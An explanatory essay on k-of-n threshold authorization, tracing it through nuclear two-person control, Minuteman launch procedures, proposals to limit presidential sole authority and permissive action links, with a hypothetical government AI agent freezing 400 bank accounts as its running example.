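# Threshold authorization, from nuclear two-person control to Byzantine quorums and government AI agents

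## Requiring several approvals before one act

A threshold rule allows an act only when enough separate parties have approved it. Armed forces apply such rules to nuclear weapons, companies to large payments, engineers to cryptographic keys, and some legislatures to the powers they grant. The US Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)*, for example, defines a way of working in which nobody has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive while alone.

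The general rule, written "k-of-n", requires at least k of n named approvers to agree. The cryptographer Adi Shamir gave it its standard notation. His *How to Share a Secret* (1979) uses the example of a company that signs its cheques digitally. Giving every executive a copy of the signing key is convenient but easy to misuse, while requiring all of them to cooperate on every cheque is safe but inconvenient. The usual compromise is to require any three executives, so a dishonest one needs two accomplices.

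### Four hundred frozen accounts

A government AI agent is an AI system that carries out acts of government, such as freezing accounts or opening investigations, on official instructions. Suppose an official orders one to freeze the bank accounts of 400 named people, and the law recognises three possible approvers: a minister, a court and a committee of the legislature.

An approver is a person or body whose approval counts under the rule. The gate is the person, device or program that checks the approvals and allows or blocks the act. Here it might be a clerk at the central bank, or a program that sits between the agent and the banks' systems. The agent is neither, since it only requests the freeze. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for groups of AI agents, where an agent may pass on an approval or ask for a payment without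 having any right to approve it.

A threshold rule can fail in two ways. A wrongful act occurs when something forbidden happens anyway, for instance when the 400 names belong to donors to an opposition party. A wrongful block occurs when something proper does not happen, such as when the accounts hold the proceeds of a fraud and the money leaves the country while the committee is in recess.

Approvers cause these failures in different ways. A captured approver is under someone else's control or acts in bad faith, and may approve anything, refuse anything, or tell different parties different things. *Beyond Centralized Policy Decision Points* (2026) describes a design in which several independent computers must vouch for a request before protected data leaves a system. It similarly assumes that a compromised computer may stay silent, sign false evidence or collude with others. An unavailable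 approver is honest but cannot answer, for example because a judge is ill, a seat is vacant or someone has lost a key.

All the counting below depends on approvals being authentic, meaning that any approval presented to the gate as the court's came from the court and that no approver is counted twice.

Freezes of this kind exist in ordinary law. Under the United Kingdom's *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, an officer who suspects on reasonable grounds that an account holds the proceeds of crime, or money meant for unlawful conduct, may apply to a court for a freezing order lasting up to two years. The officer must hold senior rank or have a senior officer's authorisation, and in the police that means an inspector or above. A freeze therefore needs two approvals, one from inside the enforcement agency and one from a court. Because the Act assigns the first approval to a rank rather than a named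 person, one inspector's absence does not delay the application.

The question arises now because an AI agent can replace the many officials who each had to cooperate for an order to be carried out. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, observes that the executive's human workforce is a check on executive power, and expects that an AI system could eventually do the work of whole bureaucracies. The Dutch government already plans to cut 25,000 civil service jobs, about 15% of the total, as part of a wider push to use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026).

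### Two numbers that add up to n + 1

Under a 2-of-3 rule, the freeze needs approval from two of the minister, the court and the committee. Anyone who captures two of them can force the freeze through, whatever the third does. They can also block it, because the one remaining approver is not enough.

The same holds whenever an act needs k of n approvals. Forcing an act takes k captured approvers. Blocking one takes at least n − k + 1, which leaves k − 1 others, one too few to approve it. The sum is k + (n − k + 1) = n + 1, which doesn't depend on k.

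| Rule | Captured approvers who can force a wrongful act (k) | Captured or unavailable approvers who can block a proper act (n − k + 1) | Sum (n + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The blocking number also applies to machines with spare parts. *Reliability properties of k-out-of-n systems with one cold standby unit* (2019) describes a k-out-of-n system as one that works while at least k components work and stops at failure number n − k + 1. Larch, a login system in which outside services keep a record of every login, uses both the threshold and the blocking number. *Accountable authentication with privacy protection* (2023) describes a version with n services, where a user needs t of them to log in and n − t + 1 to audit past logins. Auditing requires that many because any group of that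 size must include at least one service that took part in any given login.

The table shows that raising k on its own reduces one risk but increases another. Going from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 forces a corrupt minister to capture both the court and the committee instead of just one, but it also lets a single vacancy on the bench stop every freeze, proper or not. Shamir objected to unanimity for this reason, because giving each member a veto can paralyse the group.

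Adding approvers can make a rule harder to abuse or harder to block, depending on the threshold k. Adding a third approver to a 2-of-2 rule can make it 2-of-3, which is harder to block, or 3-of-3, which is harder to abuse. Improving on both counts takes two more approvers, as in the step from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5. These gains assume that the new approvers will not fail together with the existing ones, which is a strong assumption when one party appoints them all.

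NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US standards agency's catalogue of safeguards, describes dual authorisation, which requires two authorised people to approve a sensitive command. It suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. It also tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals where public safety depends on an immediate response.

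The table's figure for forcing an act assumes that every honest approver refuses. An honest judge who approves the freeze because someone showed her forged bank statements counts towards k for that act, just as a captured judge would.

The other qualification is that some approvers may be captured while others are unavailable. An absent approver can only help block a proper act, whereas a captured one can also help approve an improper act. Shamir pointed out that when n = 2k − 1, a secret key split into n pieces survives the loss of k − 1 pieces and the theft of k − 1 of the rest. For 3-of-5, that is two lost and two stolen at the same time. An approval scheme tolerates less, because the owner of a key can still use a stolen piece, but a captured approver can refuse. With two approvers absent and two captured, only one honest approver is left, so the captured approvers can block a proper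 act. Groups whose members must also agree with one another about what they have decided can need even more members.

### Honest mistakes

Most wrong approvals probably come from error rather than capture, and error follows the same pattern. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) modelled a committee that accepts a project when at least k of its n members approve. Each member is more likely to approve a good project than a bad one. They showed that in a committee of fixed size, raising k reduces the number of bad projects accepted but increases the number of good ones refused.

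In an invented example that illustrates the size of the effect, each approver judges independently and approves nine in ten proper freezes and one in ten wrongful ones.

| Rule | Proper freezes that pass | Wrongful freezes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2-of-3 | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-3 | 72.9% | 0.1% |
| 3-of-5 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| 2-of-5 | over 99.9% | 8.1% |

Unanimity among three nearly eliminates wrongful freezes but blocks more than a quarter of the proper ones. The 3-of-5 rule does better than 2-of-3 in both columns. The last row shows the danger of adding approvers without raising k, because an official with a bad order now has five people, rather than three, among whom to find two who will approve it by mistake. Sah and Stiglitz describe this as scrutiny becoming slacker, and find that the best k rises with the size of the committee, but by less than the number of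 members added.

They also give conditions for choosing k. A simple majority is best when members are as likely to pass a bad project as to refuse a good one, and the average project neither gains nor loses money. A larger k is right when the average project loses money and members are more likely to pass bad projects than to refuse good ones. For the 400 accounts, this favours a high k if wrongful orders are common or do great harm, and if the approvers tend to approve orders without much scrutiny.

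These figures are the same whether the approvers decide together or in turn. A hierarchy in which each of n levels must approve a project accepts the same projects as a committee of n that requires unanimity. The hierarchy can require fewer reviews, because the upper levels review only the projects that the lower levels have approved.

### Approvers who cannot stand in for one another

Counting approvals works only when the approvers are interchangeable. In the running example, a 2-of-3 rule would let the court and the committee freeze 400 accounts over the minister's refusal, and few people drafting a constitution would want a court to do that.

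More generally, a qualified set is any group of approvers whose joint approval is enough. In *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, written at Sandia National Laboratories around 1990, Simmons describes a bank where two vice presidents or three senior tellers can authorise a transfer. One vice president and two senior tellers should also be able to authorise it, since a vice president can act as a teller. He also discusses actions under a treaty between two states, where neither party can substitute for the other, however many of its own officers agree.

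Both numbers still apply in this wider setting. The number of captured approvers needed to force an act is the size of the smallest qualified set. Zhu and colleagues call this number the authority cut. It is one for a single signer and two for a 2-of-3 rule. The number needed to block an act is the size of the smallest group that includes at least one member of every qualified set.

Suppose the law requires approval from the minister and from either the court or the committee. Forcing a freeze still takes two approvers, but the minister alone can block one. The number needed to force a freeze and the number needed to block one now add up to three, compared with four under plain 2-of-3. With n approvers, this sum can never exceed n + 1, because if the smallest qualified set has k members, any n − k + 1 refusals leave too few approvers to form a qualified set. Giving one authority a veto may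 be right for constitutional reasons, but it gives up some of the protection that three approvers could have provided.

### Advice, consultation, review and votes on the truth

Several other arrangements involve more than one party in a decision without being threshold rules. A party is part of a threshold rule only if its refusal can affect the gate. An adviser's objection to the freeze has no effect on the gate, so advisers don't count toward k or n.

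A duty to consult requires a decision-maker to ask for others' views. The Proceeds of Crime Act allows freezing orders only for sums of at least £1,000. The Secretary of State may change that figure by regulations, but must first consult the Scottish Ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice. The provision does not require their agreement, so the minister meets the duty to consult even if both object.

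Review after the fact can be binding, but the act has already happened by then. Under the same Act, a court may set aside a freezing order at any time if an officer or anyone affected by the order applies. Review can also take years, as it has in Canada. In February 2022 the federal government invoked the Emergencies Act against protests and blockades, and required banks, insurers, crowdfunding platforms and others to freeze accounts, according to the law firm Osler's *Privacy Jurisprudence Review*. Nearly four years later, in January 2026, the Federal Court of Appeal's *2026 FCA 6* (2026) held that invoking the Emergencies Act had been unreasonable and beyond the government's legal powers, and that it had infringed the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear a further appeal, according to its docket for *Attorney General of Canada,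 et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026).

AI agents may make the gap between an act and its remedy matter more. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* raises the concern that such systems will act too fast for a court to step in beforehand, leaving injured citizens with only after-the-fact remedies, which may be inadequate.

Meeting a threshold also shows only that enough parties consented, which doesn't establish that the facts behind the act are correct. In Sah and Stiglitz's committee, the members want the same thing and are all judging whether a project is good, so each further approval is some evidence that it is. The minister, the court and the committee may be answering different questions. The minister may be deciding whether the freeze is good policy, the court whether the grounds for suspicion are reasonable, and the committee whether the government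 should be using its powers in this way. Any of the three may have taken the list of names on trust. If one of the 400 merely shares a name with a suspect, three valid approvals will freeze the wrong person's account. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about software gates, which can establish that the right parties signed but not that what they signed is correct.

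## Two-person control of nuclear weapons

American forces require two people for almost every act involving a nuclear weapon, but not for the decision to use one. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, and they must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task. The department's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a handbook on the US arsenal, also requires both people to hold clearances and certification from a reliability programme. The handbook ranks the two-person rule as the most important part of procedural security.

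### More than presence

A second person who doesn't understand the job adds little protection, because a technician could disable a safety device in front of him without arousing suspicion. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), an instruction since replaced, therefore required each team member to know the task's safety requirements, spot a wrong step promptly and act at once to stop it. Crews had to report a violation whenever a lone person in a restricted zone could have tampered with a weapon, whether or not he had done so. But a team member could step into a lavatory inside the zone, since he could not reach a weapon from there.

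The guard who controlled entry to the zone could not form a team with someone inside it, nor could two people with only interim certification form one. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) also excludes anyone with access to a category of secret information that includes ways of bypassing a weapon's protections. Such a person might take a step that a partner would not recognise as dangerous.

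Screening makes it less likely that either member is a captured approver. Candidates go through a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a personnel file review, a check of their professional qualifications and an interview. Those who pass are evaluated periodically and lose their nuclear duties if they no longer meet the standard.

Two-person control offers no protection if both members collude. Like any 2-of-2 rule, it also lets one person block the work, but that matters little in maintenance, where a refusal usually causes only a delay.

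### Launching a Minuteman missile

Two-person control also governs the launch of the Minuteman III, the American land-based intercontinental missile. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes the published steps. A squadron has 50 missiles and five launch crews of two officers each. A command centre, probably the one at the Pentagon, turns the president's order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that show the order is genuine and codes that unlock the missiles.

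Each two-officer crew takes a sealed card from a locked safe and compares its codes with those in the launch order. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), both officers must authenticate the order before sending any command to enable or launch a missile. They then enter the plan, unlock the missiles and turn their keys together at the set time. According to the historian Wellerstein's *Two-man rule* (2018), one person cannot turn both keys because they are too far apart to reach within the short interval allowed. This detail comes from an account of the older Titan II missile.

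A crew casts one vote by turning its keys, and two votes from the five crews launch the missiles. The procedure is therefore a 2-of-2 rule inside each crew and a 2-of-5 rule among the crews. Four officers from two complete crews can launch, and four officers from different crews can block a launch, since one refusal stops a crew from voting. Knight-Boyle points out that a launch would go ahead even if six officers refused. This is true when the six make up three whole crews.

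Requiring only two of a squadron's five crews makes it more likely that a launch order will be carried out, because the squadron can still launch if the other three are dead, cut off or unwilling. Protection against a rogue launch comes partly from the unlock codes, which the crews do not have until a message arrives.

It also comes from the other launch control centres. In normal operations at least two centres must monitor every missile in the squadron and be able to inhibit its launch. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorised launch command must immediately begin to inhibit it. A command from a single centre starts a timer of at least 30 minutes, which the U.S. Air Force rules describe as time for the other centres to recognise and inhibit the command. The wording implies that the command takes effect if no other centre inhibits it. If so, one surviving crew could carry out a genuine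 order after an attack had destroyed the rest. A rogue crew's command would succeed only if no other working centre inhibited it before the timer ran out.

When only one centre can monitor and inhibit the missiles, its launch panel may hold only the inhibit code in peacetime, so the crew can stop a launch but cannot start one. At higher states of readiness the Air Force may restore the launch codes, but it must then move towards having two full crews in the centre, and both crews must authenticate an order before acting on it. The second crew provides the approval that would otherwise come from another centre.

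Submarines work differently. Knight-Boyle reports that a launch needs four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer.

### Lapses and emergencies

One member of a two-person Minuteman crew may sleep on duty, but both must stay awake if the blast door is unsecured, the container of authentication cards is unlocked, or a visitor is in the room. The visitor rule exempts certain commanders who meet set conditions. In 2013 the Air Force disciplined officers after two incidents, one in North Dakota and one in Montana, in which a crew left its blast door open while one officer slept, so only the other officer could have noticed an intruder.

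A more serious failure happened in August 2007. Airmen in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, believing the missiles carried no warheads, and the bomber flew them to Louisiana. Nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours, although several teams handled the missiles in that time and each could have discovered it by checking what was inside.

Presidents have mislaid the card that proves their identity to the command centre. Knight-Boyle recounts that Bill Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months. After Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away the trousers that held his card, and the FBI found the card in a bin.

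Emergencies allow departures from the two-person rule, but only for some purposes. The 2013 Air Force instruction permitted them when people's safety or a weapon's security was under immediate threat, and it excluded war exercises. The Department of Defense manual allows deviations from its safety rules in an emergency, but never the use of a weapon without a valid, authenticated order. When a second person is unavailable, a lone guard may therefore move a warhead away from a fire, but the two-person rule still applies to using the weapon.

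### The president's sole authority

These procedures establish that an order is authentic and stop subordinates from acting alone, but they don't restrain the person who gives the order. The 2024 Department of Defense instruction names the president as the sole authority for using American nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president may ask for advice but doesn't need the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule the order.

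In the running example, two-person control would be like a rule that two clerks at the central bank must each confirm that the order to freeze 400 accounts came from the minister. The clerks would catch a forged order, and neither could freeze an account alone. But if the minister had listed the opposition's donors, the clerks would confirm that the order was authentic and the freeze would go through, no matter how many clerks had to confirm it.

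The American system thus has a 1-of-1 rule at the top, where the president alone can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The rule began as a restraint on the armed forces. On 10 August 1945, Truman ordered that there be no further atomic bombing without his express authority, and officials in his administration assumed that generals would be readier than civilians to use atomic weapons. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, judges that this assumption was probably correct at least through the 1960s, when presidents several times resisted more aggressive military advice. He also points out that a rule requiring two civilians to agree would still preserve civilian control.

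Officials have occasionally tried to add a second person informally. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, was worried by Richard Nixon's behaviour and told officers to seek approval from him or Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior officer, told those involved in nuclear command to call him if an order came in the last days of Donald Trump's first term. Knight-Boyle notes that subordinates would not have had to obey either instruction, and that Schlesinger and Milley may have been able to do little once they knew of an order.

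### What a refusal can achieve

American military law requires service members to obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones. Under the law of armed conflict, a nuclear strike must be militarily necessary, distinguish between military targets and civilians, and keep civilian harm proportionate to its aim. An officer who refuses a lawful order can be confined for up to five years in peacetime or sentenced to death in wartime.

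Few people could act on this duty. Launch officers underground know almost nothing about why an order was given, and the orders that reach them are presumed lawful. In the 1970s the Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering, who had asked during missile training how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Only the senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would have enough information to object.

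They would also need time. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in about 15. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, after allowing for detection and transmission. The command centre could send the launch message within a minute of the decision, and land-based missiles, which cannot be recalled after launch, could leave as little as two minutes after the crews receive it.

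If the president ordered a strike with no attack under way, the officers would have more opportunity to question the order. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that they would ask why the president was calling and convene other officials. He found it implausible that they would simply carry out an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead more often to consultation and a changed order than to outright refusal.

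Refusing a launch order is harder to justify in wartime. Greg Weaver, a former defence official, gave Knight-Boyle the example of a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million Americans. He considers it proportionate, provided that someone can show the strike would have that effect. An erratic president could therefore give many wartime orders that officers would have to treat as lawful. Officers' duty to refuse covers only illegal orders, so it doesn't apply to an order that is disastrous but legal.

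Wellerstein asks why nobody has formalized the military's power to stop a bad order if people rely on it. Leaving that power informal creates uncertainty in a crisis, and an officer who overrides an elected president undermines civilian control. National security scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman object on similar grounds to any safeguard that depends on disobedience without clear legal backing.

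The most famous supposed refusal took place on the Soviet submarine B-59 on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American ships dropped small explosive charges to make the submarine surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the popular version, three officers had to agree before it could fire, two were willing, and Vasili Arkhipov refused. Vadim Orlov, who was on board and is the main source, recalled the captain angrily ordering the crew to ready the torpedo, then calming down after talking with Arkhipov and the political officer. Orlov described no formal vote, and another submarine commander from the same mission doubted that the captain ever came close to firing. The incident is weak evidence for a three-person rule, though it may show that a respected colleague can change a commander's mind.

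### Countries that may require a second person

Other nuclear states appear to require a second approval at or near the top of the chain of command, although secrecy makes the details uncertain. In one version of the French system that Wellerstein describes, the president holds half of the codes and a senior military officer on his staff holds the other half. In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each carry a communications case, and a launch is believed to need at least two of them. It is unclear whether the president must be one of the two. If he must, the rule is not a plain 2-of-3, and the president alone can block a launch.

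Israel may require both the prime minister and the defence minister to agree. One person has often held both posts, and another minister reportedly takes the second role when that happens. China's system is said to require approval from the heads of two committees, but the same person headed both when Wellerstein wrote. He concludes that a system relying on separate roles must prevent one person from filling them all.

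### Proposals for a second American authority

Most American proposals would keep the president's power to respond to a nuclear attack and require someone else's agreement before other uses.

| Proposal | Who must agree with the president | When the requirement falls away | Can the president dismiss them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betts and Waxman | Defence secretary and attorney general, or their designees | Under enemy attack | Yes |
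| Nuclear First-Strike Security Act | Defence secretary | When the strike is not a first strike | Yes |
| Line of succession | Normally the vice president and the Speaker of the House | If they cannot be reached in reasonable time | No |
| Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act | Congress | After a confirmed nuclear strike | No |

**Certification by cabinet members.** Betts and Waxman proposed in 2017 that the defence secretary certify that an order is valid, meaning that it really comes from the president, and that the attorney general certify that it is legal. The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act, which Representative Scott Peters introduced in May 2025, would require the defence secretary to certify both points to Congress before a first strike.

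The first objection concerns speed. Knight-Boyle warns that officials might argue over whether an attack was under way, and so whether the requirement applied, which could confuse the chain of command and weaken deterrence. The exemption for enemy attack is meant to address this objection. It does so when missiles are plainly on their way, but it helps less with ambiguous warnings or a worsening conventional war, when a mistaken launch is also a serious danger. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* describes a launch based on miscalculation as arguably a greater risk today than a massive attack by another nuclear power.

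Knight-Boyle also regards a veto by unelected officials over an elected president as a constitutional and democratic problem. Supporters can reply that certification covers only authenticity and legality, and that the president had no right to give an illegal order in the first place. But narrowing the check in this way also reduces the number of orders it can stop. Wellerstein doubts that a legal test would prevent rash use, because the law of armed conflict leaves so much room for interpretation.

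Certification also depends on the president's own appointees. A president set on a strike could dismiss a defence secretary who refused and look for a more willing replacement. Dismissing the secretary would still take time and alert others, which has some value when no attack is under way. Allowing designees makes the system harder to disable by killing or isolating one official, but it also gives a president more people to ask for certification.

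Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter proposed that the military carry out a nuclear order only with the consent of the next two people in line for the presidency, normally the vice president and the Speaker of the House. The president cannot dismiss either of them. The vice president runs on the president's ticket, but the House chooses the Speaker, who often belongs to the other party.

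Speed is again the obvious difficulty. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2020) answers that the Federal Emergency Management Agency already tracks the president's successors and can contact them at a moment's notice, so the same system could transmit their consent. An adversary might still try to prevent retaliation by killing one of the three approvers. The proposal removes most of the benefit of such an attack by returning authority to the president alone if the others cannot be reached in reasonable time. But this clause would also let a president restore a 1-of-1 rule by cutting the others off or persuading the military that they were unreachable, so the safeguard depends on who decides that an approver is unavailable.

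The constitutional complaint about unelected officials doesn't apply to the vice president or the Speaker. But giving a legislator such as the Speaker a vote on a military order raises another problem, the separation of powers.

Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have introduced versions of the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act since at least 2017. The version Markey introduced in the U.S. Senate (2025) would bar spending on a first-use nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised that strike. It defines first use as an attack made before the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have confirmed to the president that a nuclear strike has occurred. Two of the president's appointees would therefore decide whether the requirement applied.

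Sources disagree on whether the Constitution supports the president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service describes this authority as inherent in the president's role as commander-in-chief, and Knight-Boyle sees serious difficulty in restricting how a president uses forces in a war already under way. Markey and Lieu argue that using a nuclear weapon first is plainly an act of war, and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Wellerstein finds the constitutional case for a single decision-maker weak. No statute assigns the authority to use nuclear weapons, and he sees the constitutional arguments as justifications made after the practice had developed.

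Wellerstein's own objection is that Congress would be unlikely ever to approve a first strike, and merely asking it could set off a crisis, so he regards such bills as disguised bans on first use. Such a bill also leaves the president free to respond as he likes to a nuclear terrorist attack or a single missile from a small state. In 1975, Jeremy Stone proposed requiring the consent of a majority of a committee of about a dozen congressional leaders. This is closer to a true k-of-n rule, and the committee could act faster than two full chambers, though Wellerstein still thinks the arrangement unwieldy.

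A weaker bill, the U.S. Congress' *H.R. 8902* (2022), would have required the defence secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war, but it would not have given members any power to stop the order. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Neither the Markey–Lieu bill nor the Nuclear First-Strike Security Act had become law by early December 2026. Both will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they pass before then.

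## Permissive action links and the difference between a rule and a lock

Two technicians can break the two-person rule if they both agree to, because the weapon works whether or not they follow it. A permissive action link, or PAL, removes part of that weakness. The Department of Defense defines it as a device, in or attached to a nuclear weapon system, that prevents arming or launch until someone enters a prescribed code. Other people hold the code, so those who have the weapon cannot use it even if they all want to.

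The two-person rule is an instruction, backed by training, screening and punishment. *Always/Never*, from the US weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, calls a permissive action link (PAL) an engineered barrier, which works against someone who already has access to the weapon. Sandia recommended both the rule and PALs in October 1961, according to the National Security Archive (2022).

Adding a lock to a two-person team makes the code holder a third approver, so any conspiracy has to include someone outside the team. But the code holder or a broken radio link can now also block a proper use.

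### American bombs on allied aircraft

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons in Western Europe for its NATO allies to use in a war, but the weapons were supposed to stay in American custody until then. Late that year, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases with Harold Agnew, a senior scientist from the Los Alamos laboratory. At one airbase Agnew saw German fighter-bombers already carrying nuclear bombs, guarded by a young American soldier. He asked the soldier what he would do if the pilots ran out and took off without permission. The soldier wasn't sure, and Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs, as Burr (2014) recounts in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*.

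Chet Holifield, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, called this arrangement "token custody" at a closed session of the committee (1962). The allies effectively had the weapons, and he feared sabotage, or a "Colonel's Revolt" in a country with an unstable government. One base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris. Agnew had proposed an electronic lock with a master control that the Americans would keep.

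Commanders of units with nuclear weapons already had orders not to fire without specific authority from the American commander in Europe, according to a National Security Archive briefing book that OpEdNews reprinted. The same source describes an official review, the Partridge report, which judged the safeguards on weapons under American control adequate but recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allies. An order not to fire restrains only an officer who means to obey it, so it would not stop a rebel colonel who had taken over the base.

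The National Security Archive reports that John F. Kennedy wondered whether control of these weapons "actually conformed to law", and that he and his national security adviser stopped sending more until they had plans for locks. The pause ended in spring 1962. The *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) describes a plan to send about 1,000 more warheads, which would bring the total for allied forces to roughly 1,580 by July. Kennedy required top priority for the locks, starting with the Jupiter missile, but officials told the committee that the warheads would go out before the locks were ready.

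On 6 June 1962 Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces were to use them. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) includes the memo in which his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave him five options. The narrowest covered the Jupiter missiles and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, for about $3 million. The widest, which Kennedy chose, also covered weapons for American forces in Europe and for carrier aircraft in European waters. It would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

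Wiesner listed four possible purposes for such a lock, each technically harder to achieve than the one before, and was candid about the limits of the available equipment.

| Purpose of the lock | Wiesner's assessment in 1962 |
|---|---|
| Stopping a single deranged person | Existing measures did this in part, and locks would probably be decisive |
| Meeting the legal and political requirements of US control | Outside his review |
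| Stopping unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat | Locks would certainly deter it |
| Making a weapon unusable after an organised group or foreign power had seized it | Not fully achievable without further development |

The memo also left open who would have the combination. Wiesner wrote that any level of command could hold it, including the American officer guarding the weapon. Giving it to that officer would restore the existing system's readiness, but also its weaker control. The lock could therefore give a distant headquarters a veto or add very little control, depending on who had the combination.

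### Always and never

American weapons engineers summarise the requirements for a nuclear weapon as "always/never". It must always work when the president orders its use and never detonate otherwise. In threshold terms, failing "always" is a wrongful block and failing "never" is a wrongful act, though "never" also covers accidents in which nobody approved anything.

Keeping nuclear weapons usable after an attack can conflict with preventing their unauthorized use. Feaver (2017) told a Senate committee in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* that an enemy who thought a first strike could make the American arsenal unusable would have a strong incentive to attack early in a crisis. Giving lower commanders the authority to launch reduces that incentive, but it also makes it more likely that someone uses a weapon without permission or in the confusion of battle. He thought the best balance depends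 on the technology and the threat.

Locks most directly help ensure that nuclear weapons are never used without authorization, but the armed forces resisted them. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Holifield's committee that the country could be "disarmed in effect" by a device hurried into service. Communications would be unreliable in a nuclear war, and American troops might find their weapons inoperative because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters. The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness.

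Holifield shared some of this concern, although his committee had asked for the locks. He wanted them where an ally might seize a weapon. He thought that locks on American ships, where the weapons were entirely in American hands, would risk delay for no benefit.

Pride was involved too. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, reports that officers resented the idea that the American military could not be trusted. They reacted the same way to another safety device, a sensor that completes the arming of a weapon only in flight. Sandia staff called it a "goofproofer", and Air Force officers bluntly replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

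According to Bellovin, the generals came to accept the locks because locked weapons could go closer to the front, since Soviet troops who captured one could not fire it. This partly answers the Joint Chiefs' argument. A lock makes each weapon a little less certain to work, but it can make commanders willing to spread weapons out, which makes them harder to destroy in a first strike.

Feaver describes a further difficulty, which he calls the "paradox of control". The more tightly senior commanders restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to work around the restrictions to do their jobs. The commanders may then not know how the system really works.

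### A slow spread

The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme top priority in March of that year. Sandia National Laboratories' *History of the Mk 49 Warhead* dates the refitting of Jupiter warheads with a coded switch to September 1962, only five months after the request for one. Accounts differ on whether the missiles in Turkey had the switches by the time of the Cuban missile crisis the following month.

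Elsewhere progress took decades. Kennedy's order covered weapons in NATO commands but not the long-range missiles based in the United States. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) put off a decision on those missiles until a feasibility report was ready. Bellovin found that some weapons in Greece or Turkey were still unprotected in 1974, when the army and air force of one of those countries reportedly confronted each other over American weapons. In 1981 half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks. American submarine missiles had a comparable control system only by 1997.

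### Principles in the published record

The details of PALs are secret, but official handbooks and histories describe the main principles. One is to build the lock into the weapon. The first programme had to fit locks to existing weapons, and some bombs received only a mechanical lock as a stopgap. Wiesner therefore recommended designing an electronic lock into every future weapon, so that the option of using one would always exist. Bellovin, a computer security researcher, draws the general lesson that access control should find the one path every use must take and block that path.

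Another principle is to keep the secret out of the device. Bellovin infers from the published literature that a PAL does not contain the information needed to arm the weapon, so nobody can learn it by studying the lock. The Department of Defense handbook similarly requires, for a separate safety switch that guards against accidents, that a person enter the signal showing human intent and that the weapon not store it. Submarine and bomber crews, like Minuteman crews, need a code from outside before they can use their weapons.

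Keeping the code away from the weapon separates custody from authorization. Custody means having the weapon and being responsible for guarding, moving and maintaining it. Authorization is the power to permit its use. Holifield complained that American custody had become a fiction, since allied pilots sat in aircraft with working bombs. With a lock on the bomb and the code held elsewhere, an ally could keep the aircraft armed and ready while the United States still decided whether the bomb could be used.

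The last principle is that a weapon should fail into a safe state. According to the handbook, safety engineers focus on how things fail, and reliability engineers on what must work. American weapons contain parts designed to fail in a fire or crash before the barriers against detonation do. Newer PALs permanently disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. Some weapons also have a system that destroys critical components if it detects an attempt at unauthorised access. All of these protections make a weapon unusable to prevent a detonation, and Feaver warns that a system prone to "fail impotent" could undermine deterrence.

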